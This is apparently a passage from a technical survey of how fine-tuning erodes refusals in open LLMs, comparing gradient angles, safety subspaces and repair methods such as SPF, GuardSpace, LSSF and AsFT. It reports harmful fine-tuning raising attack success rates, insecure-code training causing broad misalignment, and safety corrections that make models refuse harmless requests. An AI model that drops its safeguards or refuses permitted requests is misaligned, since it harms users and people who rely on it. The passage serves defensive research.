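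A cosine can be far from what chance would produce and still have little practical importance. Gradient surgery, which removes the conflicting component, reduces first-order progress on the task by a fraction equal to the square of the cosine. The loss is 0.04% at a cosine of −0.02 and 2.6% at −0.16, the cosine Yi and colleagues found with entirely harmful data.

The damage to safety also depends on the lengths of the gradients. If the cosine is −0.02 and the task gradient is fifty times as long as the safety gradient, each task step raises the safety loss as much as a safety step at the same learning rate would lower it. The effects of a small cosine also add up if it keeps the same sign for thousands of steps, whereas the effects of chance cosines mostly cancel.

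### Do safety gradients occupy only a few directions?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claims about gradient geometry in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They report that in safety-trained models, safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all of them, while task gradients spread over many more. They also report that the two are often negatively correlated, which creates conflict during fine-tuning, and that a single safety example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

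Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), builds on all three. It estimates the safety subspace efficiently and removes from each task gradient the components that conflict with it. With a single safety direction, this amounts to applying PCGrad's correction to the task gradient alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that training with SPF still converges on the task and that the drift in safety is bounded. In their experiments, SPF preserved task performance and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning data were adversarial. The protection also held up under prolonged fine-tuning and against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

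If the safety subspace has low rank, such a method would sacrifice little task progress. For example, if a task gradient spread evenly over 10,000 directions and the safety subspace took up 20 of them, removing the whole overlap would reduce first-order task progress by 0.2%. A task gradient with only 0.2% of its squared length inside the safety subspace also can't have a cosine beyond about ±0.045 with any gradient in that subspace. So if SPF barely reduces task progress, the conflict it removes must be mild at each step, and the harm must come from gradient lengths and from accumulation across steps.

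Two subspaces can't be negatively correlated, because a subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite. They can overlap, but only the gradients inside them can point in opposing directions. Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute that safety has a subspace of its own, since the subspaces that amplified safe behaviour in their experiments also amplified useful behaviour.

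*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a second paper with the same first author, gives figures on the rank of safety gradients. It computes the gradient of the loss on a safety example and applies a singular value decomposition to the gradient for each weight matrix. This splits the gradient into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called a singular value. The squared singular values add up to the gradient's squared length, often called its energy. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the 10 largest pieces held 75% of the energy and the 20 largest held 86%. The top 20 held 92% in Llama 3.1 8B, 94% in Mistral 7B and 95% in Qwen 2.5 7B. These models' weight matrices have thousands of rows and columns, so 20 pieces is a small fraction of the number a gradient could have.

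Some of that follows from the length of the examples. A weight matrix's gradient on one example is a sum of one rank-one piece per token, so a 50-token example can't produce a rank above 50, whatever its content. The paper makes most of its repairs with a 16-word example, a question about bypassing security checks and a short refusal. The published energy figures cover only safety gradients and don't include a mathematics problem of the same length for comparison.

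Ordinary training gradients are also fairly concentrated. *No Subspace to Track* (2026) finds that in the Pythia language models with 160 million and 1 billion weights, between a few and about 20 directions hold half of a gradient's energy, and the rest is spread thinly across many others. Safety gradients look more concentrated, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the measurements used different models and different amounts of text per gradient.

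*Safety at One Shot* also measured how well one example represents the whole safety set, which had 256 harmful instructions. Its similarity score is

$$\phi = \frac{\|U_1^{\top} U_2\|_F^2}{\min(\text{rank}\,U_1,\ \text{rank}\,U_2)}$$

Here the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the left singular vectors of the two gradients, which describe the output side of each weight matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are orthogonal. One general refusal scored between 0.85 and 0.94 against the batch, depending on the model. The weakest of the three general examples scored 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.90 on Qwen.

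These scores are high, but $\phi$ squares every inner product and so ignores sign, which means a gradient and its exact negative would score 1. The scores support the claim that safety examples act on the same few directions, but they can't establish that the examples push the same way along those directions.

The repair experiments are better evidence on that point. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 95.5%, and ten passes over one well-chosen refusal brought it down to 0. Mistral went from 23.6% to 98.5% and back to 16.4%, safer than at the start. After Llama was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the repair cut the ASR from 7.6% to 0 and left accuracy at 84.9%. The fine-tuned model was therefore not on the Pareto front, since a nearby model was just as good at mathematics and refused more harmful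 requests. Even if the gradients conflicted during fine-tuning, Llama did not have to lose safety to reach that accuracy.

Other results in the paper fit less well with a single shared direction. Harmful data had raised the ASR of one version of Llama 2 to 95.2%. With a general refusal as the safety example, the rate fell to 0, but it fell only to 16.4% with a refusal about malware and 15.2% with one about financial advice. If every refusal pushed the model the same way, these should have worked about equally well. Using more safety examples added little safety and noticeably reduced performance on the customer's task, writing database queries.

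The researchers also tried adding the top components of the safety gradient directly to the weights, without further training. Twenty components were enough to restore refusals. But when they scaled the correction to more than about 1.2 times its standard size, the model began refusing harmless requests. Moving the weights in this direction seems to restore safety at least partly by making the model refuse more in general.

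Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found the same thing by comparing gradients. They studied harmless prompts that look risky, and computed two gradients for each: $g_{\text{help}}$ for the correct helpful answer and $g_{\text{refuse}}$ for a mistaken refusal. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the safety gradient was more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$. To first order, a safety step changes the model's log-odds of refusing such a prompt, relative to helping, by

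$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\ g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

When this similarity is positive, training the model to refuse harmful requests also trains it to refuse harmless ones. This conflict with usefulness is narrow, because gradients from plainly harmless prompts had little similarity to the safety gradient.

Chen and colleagues use "low rank" in a different sense. They stack the whole gradients of many examples as the rows of one matrix and measure how many directions account for its energy, so the number of tokens per example doesn't limit the rank. They found that safety gradients were concentrated and similar to each other, while gradients from harmless prompts were dispersed. The single-example spectra don't include this comparison between types of data.

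Safety gradients may be so alike simply because refusals are alike. The 14 sample refusals that *Safety at One Shot* prints from its safety data all begin with "I", and 12 begin with "I cannot". Harmless answers, such as recipes or Python code, have no common opening.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, explains why refusals that start with the same word tend to have aligned gradients. At the model's last layer, the gradient of the loss on a refusal's first word contains a fixed vector for that word, so refusals that share the word also share the vector. In tests on a small open model, more varied openings could raise the gradients' effective rank. Some of the low rank therefore comes from the training texts, and a developer could change it by rewriting them. The tests don't establish how much of the low rank in larger models comes from repeated openings.

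### Conflict in individual attention heads

A whole-model cosine can hide conflict in individual attention heads. For example, if 100 heads have gradients of equal length, and 90 have a cosine of +0.1 while 10 have a cosine of −0.9, the overall cosine is zero. CAST looks for the conflicting heads before safety training begins.

It gives each head $h$ two scores. The first is the angle between the safety and capability gradients for that head, rescaled to run from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions):

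$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\ g_{\text{cap}}(h)\big)}{2}$$

The second measures what the head does. The researchers switch the head off and record how much the model's MMLU accuracy changes and how much its refusal rate changes. They convert both changes to percentile ranks between 0 and 1, $\tilde H_{\text{gen}}$ and $\tilde H_{\text{safe}}$, and compute

$$S(h) = \exp\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}(h) - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\big)$$

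A head that matters for general knowledge but not for refusals scores above 1. The conflict score is $C(h) = O(h)\,S(h)$. The gradients and the switching-off tests used 500 MMLU questions and 500 harmful prompts.

To test the map, the researchers ranked the heads by conflict score and split them into four equal groups. They ran the same safety training on one group at a time while freezing the other heads. The table gives average scores for general ability and safety, in that order. Higher is better for both.

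| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

For each group of heads, we can divide the ability lost by the safety gained. In the lowest-conflict quarter, training lost 0.15 to 0.19 points of ability per point of safety gained. In the highest-conflict quarter, the loss was 0.41 on Llama, 0.81 on Mistral and 1.10 on Qwen, between two and seven times as much. In a random quarter, it was about 0.3 on all three models. Extending the training from the lowest-conflict quarter to as many as three-quarters of the heads reduced ability further and left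 safety about the same.

Safety training reduces ability more through some heads than others, and the map shows some of this variation in advance. Support for the paper's stronger claim, that a small group of heads causes most of the lost ability, varies by model. Qwen lost 22 points when only the highest-conflict quarter of its heads was trained, compared with 27 when all of them were. Llama lost 10 points compared with 29, and the 10-point loss was only slightly worse than the loss from training a random quarter.

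Training all the heads cut Llama's GSM8K score from 87.4% to 20.8%, but its MMLU score only from 59.4% to 46.3%. In sample outputs printed in the paper, the model had stopped writing out its working and just stated an answer, which in one case was right. Part of the drop is therefore a change in how the model answers, and examples with written-out working might repair it.

Gradient angles may contribute little to the result. $S(h)$ can vary by a factor of about 7.4, from $e^{-1}$ to $e$, but if the heads' cosines all lay between −0.1 and 0.1, $O(h)$ would vary only from 0.45 to 0.55. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on the switching-off tests. In the paper's ablation, neither score made good predictions without the other, so the angles carry some information but are not enough on their own.

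*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* reports correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the combined score and the cost of training. Each correlation comes from only four groups of heads, so it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison between the highest and lowest quarters is more convincing because it averages three training runs for each setting.

The researchers repeated the training with PCGrad, using MMLU questions to compute the capability gradient. If gradient conflict causes the loss of ability, PCGrad should reduce that loss, and it often did. With all heads trained, Llama's general ability rose from 36.8 to 59.7, while safety fell by less than one point. With only the highest-conflict quarter of heads trained, Mistral's score rose from 19.3 to 34.9, close to the original model's 35.5. In Qwen, however, PCGrad raised the score for that quarter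 only from 54.8 to 55.7, and it lowered the score for a random quarter from 70.5 to 57.7. MMLU may be the wrong reference for Qwen, because nearly all of its loss was in mathematics, and the researchers found that the conflict map changes with the subject of the capability data.

The map also covers only the query matrices, one of several sets of weights in each attention head. It leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights and much of its factual knowledge. Because the researchers draw the map once, before training, it can't show conflict that moves to other heads later.

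### What mean-centring does to a picture of gradients

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, set out to explain a finding by Betley and colleagues. They had fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The effect disappeared when the user's prompts in the training data said that the insecure code was for teaching or testing. The answers in the two datasets were identical, so the difference came from how the request was framed.

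Giordani computed gradients on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct for 400 examples from each of two datasets, one that teaches misbehaviour and one that is comparatively harmless. This is close to comparison C, harmful fine-tuning against useful fine-tuning. The gradients covered only the output matrix of the final attention layer, which has 26,214,400 weights and a chance baseline of 0.0002. In the 800 by 800 grid of cosines, gradients from the same dataset were often similar, and gradients from different datasets were often orthogonal or opposed. Giordani interprets this as a sign that the two datasets would push the model in different and possibly opposing directions.

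Before taking the cosines, however, Giordani mean-centred the gradients, which means subtracting the average of all 800 from each one. This step largely determines the signs in the picture. Let $a$ be the average gradient of the first dataset and $b$ that of the second. The datasets are the same size, so the overall average is $(a+b)/2$. After subtraction, the two averages become

$$a - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad b - \frac{a+b}{2} = -\frac{a-b}{2}$$

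After centring, the average gradients $a$ and $b$ point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the angle between them was before. Suppose $a = (10, 1)$ and $b = (10, -1)$. Their cosine is 0.98, and a step that lowers one loss lowers the other almost as fast. Centring turns them into $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with a cosine of −1. Centred gradients of individual examples also conflict on average. The mean inner product between one from each dataset is $-\|a-b\|^2/4$, which is negative unless the two averages are identical.

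Centring is a sensible way to test whether two groups of gradients differ, because it removes the component they share. Giordani's grid is good evidence that they do differ, even though the model was learning to produce the same code in both cases. But training uses the uncentred gradients, which include the shared component. Because the answers are identical, that component could be large, and the two datasets' gradients could be strongly aligned before centring.

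The difference between the groups also has more than one possible cause. Giordani describes the two styles of prompt as similar in length and format, but in the printed examples the educational prompts are considerably longer and end with the same note about legitimate purposes. This repeated wording could make their gradients similar regardless of intent. Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets could cause the effect, and calls the gradient evidence circumstantial. The published grids contain only the cosines after centring, but the cosines before centring determine whether training on one dataset would undo the effects of the other.

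## Comparisons of whole weight updates: is there a separate safety subspace?

A gradient describes one step from one set of weights, but fine-tuning takes many steps. Some researchers therefore study the weight update, which is the weights after training minus the weights before. The update includes the optimiser's rescaling, the effects of curvature and the build-up of small conflicts, all of which a raw gradient leaves out. Much of the noise from individual batches also averages out. But because the update compares only the first and last weights, it misses damage that training did early and later repaired.

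Most of this work is about whether safety has a subspace of its own, meaning a set of directions in weight space that affect refusals and little else. If it does, a developer could protect those directions and let fine-tuning use all the others. Low-rank safety gradients don't establish that such a subspace exists, because the few directions that dominate them could also matter for mathematics.

### Ranking the directions in an update

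A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition splits a change $\Delta$ to that matrix into ranked pieces, just as it does a gradient:

$$\Delta = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \cdots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0$$

Each piece responds to inputs along $v_i$ and changes the output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The directions $u_1$ to $u_k$ hold at least as much of the update's energy as any other set of $k$ output directions.

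Let $U_k$ be the matrix with those $k$ directions as its columns, and let $P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}$. Multiplying a later update $\Delta_T$ by $P_k$ keeps only the part that changes the output along those directions. Multiplying it by $I - P_k$ keeps only the rest. Ponkshe et al. measure how much of the later update lies in the subspace with the energy-kept ratio:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta_T) = \frac{\|P_k \Delta_T\|_F^2}{\|\Delta_T\|_F^2}$$

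Suppose safety training changed a small matrix by $\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. The top output direction is (1, 0), and it holds 90% of the energy. Fine-tuning then changes the matrix by $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$. Projecting this onto the top direction keeps the first row, which has 5 of the 9 units of energy, so the ratio is 0.56. This is only slightly above the one half expected by chance, since a random choice of $k$ directions out of $M$ keeps $k/M$ of the energy on average.

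### The case against a separate subspace

Ponkshe et al. looked for a safety subspace in five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Their main candidate came from the alignment update, the difference in weights between the released chat model and its base model. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they made a second candidate by fine-tuning base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels.

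They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5. As controls, they repeated each projection with a random selection of the alignment update's directions, and with the top directions of a random matrix.

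The useful and harmful updates were no more concentrated in the top alignment directions than in other directions. The amount of energy kept grew linearly with the number of directions, at the same rate as in the controls. The effect on behaviour was less consistent. Each cell in the table gives the scores before fine-tuning, with a random quarter of the directions kept, with the top alignment quarter kept, and with the full update, in that order.

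| Model | Accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 / 0.50 / 0.53 / 0.61 | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.80 / 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.72 | 1.47 / 1.50 / 1.71 / 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.81 | 1.30 / 1.40 / 1.56 / 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 / 0.17 / 0.21 / 0.36 | 2.80 / 3.05 / 3.29 / 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 / 0.30 | 1.74 / 1.91 / 2.34 / 3.41 |

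The alignment quarter accounted for more of the harm than the random quarter in all five models, and for more of the mathematical skill in four. Ponkshe et al. conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to these directions, whatever it is trained to do.

The two smallest models fit that conclusion well, but the 7B models fit it less well. In Llama 2, the alignment quarter reproduced 36% of the rise in harmfulness and 40% of the gain in accuracy, compared with 10% and 30% for the random quarter. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the alignment quarter reproduced 32% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 12% for the random quarter, but produced no gain in accuracy. The alignment directions may therefore be somewhat more specific to harm in larger models, but the evidence is thin because the paper rounds accuracy to two decimals and Llama 2 gained only 0.10 in total.

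There is less evidence for a very small safety subspace. When Ponkshe et al. kept only the top 1% of alignment directions, about 40 in a matrix with 4,096 rows, Llama 2's harmfulness score was 1.81, barely above its starting score of 1.74. This shows that harmful training did not work through those directions alone.

They also tried to filter harm out of the contaminated update by removing its components along the top alignment directions. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Compared with random removal, accuracy fell faster and harmfulness at about the same rate, so aiming at the alignment directions brought no benefit. In Llama 2, contaminated training had raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. After a projection that used half the directions, the scores were 0.25 and 2.15, and the random matrix gave the same two numbers. (The table's caption describes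 keeping the alignment directions and the text describes removing them. At one half, the result matches chance on either reading.)

These figures also show why controls matter. Even with random directions, the projection kept half of Llama 2's accuracy gain but only 31% of the added harm. Simply making this update smaller improved the trade-off. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the trade-off got worse, with 14% of the gain and 45% of the harm remaining.

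The alignment update might just be the wrong place to look, so Ponkshe et al. also compared the updates with each other. For each one, they took the smallest set of output directions that holds a chosen share of its energy. With these directions as the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, the Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO) has the same form, and the same range from 0 to 1, as the similarity score in *Safety at One Shot*:

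$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^{\top} Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

Two random subspaces with $k_V$ and $k_W$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional space have an average overlap score of $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$. For example, the average is 0.05 for subspaces of 50 and 100 dimensions in a 2,000-dimensional space.

If safety had its own subspace, training that adds safety and training that destroys it should both change the weights there. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were never the closest pair in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models that Ponkshe et al. safety-tuned themselves, the mathematics and alignment updates overlapped most.

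This is good evidence that the updates share directions, but MSO ignores sign, so the updates could push in opposite ways along those directions. Similar training can also produce overlap. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas the model's developer produced the alignment update with other data and methods.

Ponkshe et al. found the same pattern when they safety-trained Llama 3.2 1B with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and when they projected one layer at a time in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU accuracy barely changed and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so the projections had not made the models incompetent or overcautious.

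However, their safety-specific candidate may be a poor guide to where safety lies in the weights, because the safety tuning behind it made the models only slightly safer. It lowered harmfulness from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama 2 and from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama 3.2, on a scale that ends at 5.

### Two methods built on a safety subspace

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, claim that safety occupies a low-rank subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capabilities. Their method repairs a model after fine-tuning. They first train the safe model on 500 harmful answers and reverse the resulting update, which gives a "safety vector" $\delta_{\text{safe}}$. Adding all of this vector to a fine-tuned model can restore refusals but also damages other abilities. So they run 128 harmful prompts with refusals through the safe model, apply singular value decomposition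 to each layer's outputs, and add only the part of the vector that lies along the main output directions:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha P \delta_{\text{safe}}$$

An entropy measure of the singular values sets the number of directions in each matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair.

After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, its accuracy was 0.63 and it replied safely to 4% of AdvBench requests. Repairing the model with LSSF raised safe replies to 100%, with accuracy at 0.64. RESTA, an earlier method that adds the whole safety vector, raised safe replies to 33% and cut accuracy to 0.25.

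A second experiment tests the claim of isolation more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which raised its safety score on AdvBench from 0.87 to 0.98 but cut its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 81.7 to 35.0. They then added only the projected part of that update to the original model. The safety score again reached 0.98, and the IFEval score was 81.9.

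Most of the lost ability therefore came from parts of the update that safety did not need. The remaining directions may still affect more than safety. Zhou and colleagues added one vector within their subspace, with a chosen sign and strength, and a different movement in the same subspace could still affect mathematics. Their mathematical argument for the separation assumes that the part of the update that suppresses ability has no effect on safety, which is close to what they want to prove.

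The experiments also lack a random subspace of equal rank as a control. The nearest control, DARE, drops random entries of the update and scales up the rest to compensate, so it does not test whether scaling down the whole safety vector would have worked as well.

GuardSpace prevents damage during fine-tuning instead of repairing it afterwards. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, begin with the inputs that each weight matrix receives when the model reads harmful prompts. If $X$ holds these inputs as its columns, then $C = XX^{\top}$ describes which input directions harmful prompts use. The method uses $C$ in two ways. It decomposes $WC$ to find the parts of the weights that matter least on harmful prompts, and lets fine-tuning start from the 128 weakest. It also builds a projector $P$ onto the null space of $C$, the input directions that the harmful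 prompts do not use, and restricts the LoRA update to $BAP$. Since $PX = 0$,

$$(W' + BAP)X = W'X$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. However $B$ and $A$ change, the matrix gives the same output as before on those harmful inputs.

The projector also blocks much of what the model could learn from harmful training data. How an example changes a weight matrix depends on the inputs the matrix receives from that example. If a harmful example resembles the prompts behind $P$, the projector removes nearly all of its inputs, so the example can hardly change the weights. In practice the guarantee is probably approximate, because 520 prompts can contain more tokens than a matrix has input dimensions, leaving few or no directions completely unused.

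Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. The harmful score is again the share of replies flagged as unsafe.

| Version | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Starting from the weakest parts, no projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Full GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

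Separating the weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant parts gave almost no protection by itself. The projector provided nearly all the protection, and it can work even if no direction is exclusive to safety. Harmful and harmless prompts share common words and grammar, so some of the input directions it blocks must also be used in processing ordinary text. The model can still learn the task if enough directions remain unblocked.

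With GuardSpace, accuracy rose in Llama 2. In Gemma 2 9B, it reached 70.2%, compared with 76.2% for a method that mixes safety examples into the training data and had the same harmful score of 2.8%. The projector also needs enough harmful prompts. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220. Zhang and colleagues did not test a random projector of the same rank.

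### Is it dangerous to move away from the alignment direction?

Many projection methods are based on the idea that moving along safety directions is what endangers safety. SaLoRA, for example, confines LoRA updates to directions orthogonal to the model's safety features, and step-by-step gradient projection removes the part of each task gradient that opposes safety. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue the reverse in *AsFT*. They define the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, and report that moving along it mostly preserves safety, while moving orthogonally to it quickly destroys safety. They call the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

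One piece of evidence is that, before a model became unsafe, they could push it 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a harmful fine-tuning direction in Llama 2, 44 times as far in Qwen 2 and 67 times as far in Gemma 2. They also found a cosine of about 0.0006 between the alignment direction and harmful updates. If harmful fine-tuning reversed alignment training, the cosine would be close to −1, so it evidently moves the weights in a different direction. This agrees with the low overlap that Ponkshe et al. found between alignment and harmful updates.

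Movement orthogonal to the alignment direction is not dangerous in general. Random directions are nearly orthogonal to it, and earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on found that models stay safe under moderate random changes, so the harmful directions must be a small part of the orthogonal space. Movement along the alignment direction can also be unsafe, because going far enough backwards along it recreates the base model.

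AsFT turns the idea into a training penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_{\perp}\Delta W\|^2$$

where $C_{\perp}$ removes the part of the update $\Delta W$ that lies along the alignment direction, so that the penalty falls on everything else. In Llama 2 7B Chat with 10% harmful data, the average harmful score over four tasks fell from 35.5% to 6.9%, and average performance on the tasks rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. When Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, the harmful score stayed high at every value of $\lambda$.

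A simpler explanation fits both results. If $C_{\perp}$ removes only one direction, as the definition suggests, it leaves nearly all of a typical update in place. An update with a cosine of 0.0006 to the alignment direction keeps more than 99.9999% of its length. Penalizing what remains is then almost the same as penalizing the total size of the update, which holds the model near its starting point in every direction. The reverse penalty acts on almost none of the update, so it could hardly have helped. A plain penalty on size would test this explanation, but the published comparisons don't include one by itself. The closest baseline, Lisa, combines such a penalty with alternating safety and task training.

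Later tests are consistent with AsFT limiting learning in general. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found that AsFT cut Llama 2 7B's average attack success rate from 20.8% to 5.3%, but also cut its GSM8K accuracy from 41.2% to 19.7%. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 36.6%. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy instead rose by about four points, but its attack success rate did not improve.

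### How far the results can be reconciled

No study here demonstrates a subspace that serves only safety, but a defence can work without one. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using "subspace" to mean different things.

| Work | Source of the subspace or direction | How the method uses it | Random subspace of equal size as a control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe et al. | Main output directions of a weight difference | Keeps or removes that part of an update | Yes |
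| Zhou and colleagues (LSSF) | Layer outputs on harmful prompts with refusals | Adds back part of a safety vector | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (GuardSpace) | Layer inputs on harmful prompts | Blocks updates that act on those inputs | No |
| Yang and colleagues (AsFT) | The whole weight difference as one direction | Penalises movement away from it | No, only in the cosine comparison |

Ponkshe et al. project only the output side of each matrix, while GuardSpace restricts the input side. Mathematics and refusals could depend on the same output directions but reach them from different inputs. The negative result is therefore strong evidence against filters based on the main output directions of a weight difference, but much weaker evidence against GuardSpace. Subspaces from safety gradients differ from those based on weight differences because they describe which small steps would change refusals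 now, rather than which changes alignment training made. *CSULoRA (2026)*, which corrects LoRA updates using the difference between aligned and base weights, acknowledges that the subspace it uses is only a proxy and may be entangled with learning unrelated to safety.

The two spaces also differ greatly in size. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a quarter of the output directions allows changes in about 4.2 million dimensions, while AsFT's alignment direction is a single dimension within the whole model. The two findings are compatible because harmful updates can easily lie in the larger space even if movement along AsFT's direction is harmless.

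Kim and colleagues accept that safety and task learning are entangled in the original weights, but report that a change of coordinates makes them easier to separate. Their method, WSR-Tune, rotates each weight matrix to match the model's activations on safety data, then freezes the 10% of coordinates with the largest safety gradients. Rotation changes which directions a developer can freeze one coordinate at a time, though it doesn't create new ones. In Llama 2 7B Chat, freezing important weights without rotation gave an attack success rate of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%. Adding rotation made the model a little safer, with an attack success rate of 6.9%, but slightly less accurate, at 39.0%.

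Whether a projection appears to protect safety also depends on the fine-tuning data used in the test. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports that a Llama model with 3 billion weights refused 99% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning with SaLoRA, compared with 95% after ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the data was harmful, SaLoRA's attack success rate was 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen, not far below the 94% to 96% for ordinary LoRA. A subspace that protects against accidental loss of safety may offer little protection against examples that directly teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

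Better controls, such as shrinking the update by a matched amount, could settle more of the dispute. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this control with projection onto an alignment subspace. Projection restored refusals better after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but no better when the attacker had adapted to the defence. The alignment directions therefore carry some information about safety, so a purely negative reading of Ponkshe et al. would go too far.

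Finally, Ponkshe et al. tested only linear subspaces, and overlap between those is weaker evidence of entanglement than it may seem. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces, and concluded that safety is not linearly separable. But two groups of points on a map can lie on opposite sides of a straight line and still each spread in every direction, so that both span the same two-dimensional space. Ponkshe et al. accept that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusals within one fixed model, but dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that serves only safety and survives further training.

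## Why fine-tuning with little gradient conflict can still remove refusals

Angles between gradients and overlaps between updates show how two kinds of training are related, but not whether that relation causes the loss of refusals. To test that, a researcher has to vary the amount of conflict while keeping the rest of the training the same. If conflict is the main cause, fine-tuning on harmless examples with little conflict should leave refusals mostly intact. In the one direct test so far, this kind of fine-tuning still removed many refusals.

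### Harmless examples with low conflict

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues worked with three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was the chat model as Meta released it, and the researchers gave the other two extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the released model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2%, and the other two had 0%.

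They then fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Some runs used random examples, and others used those with the least conflict, according to one of two selection methods from earlier work.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | ASR before | Low conflict, method 1 | Low conflict, method 2 | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
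| As released | 6.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Compared with random examples, method 1 prevented 14% to 35% of the rise in attack success rate (ASR). Method 2 prevented 14% and 26% of the rise in two versions but made it larger in the third. The paper's introduction describes the damage from low-conflict and random examples as comparable, which hardly fits a drop in ASR from 83.0% to 54.2%. A later passage, which fits the figures better, concludes that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that severe damage can occur with little conflict.

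The numbers are noisy, since they come from only two random seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, the results for fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples are 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6%, which differ from those in the table by up to four points. The one case where low-conflict examples did worse than random ones, by seven points, may therefore be noise.

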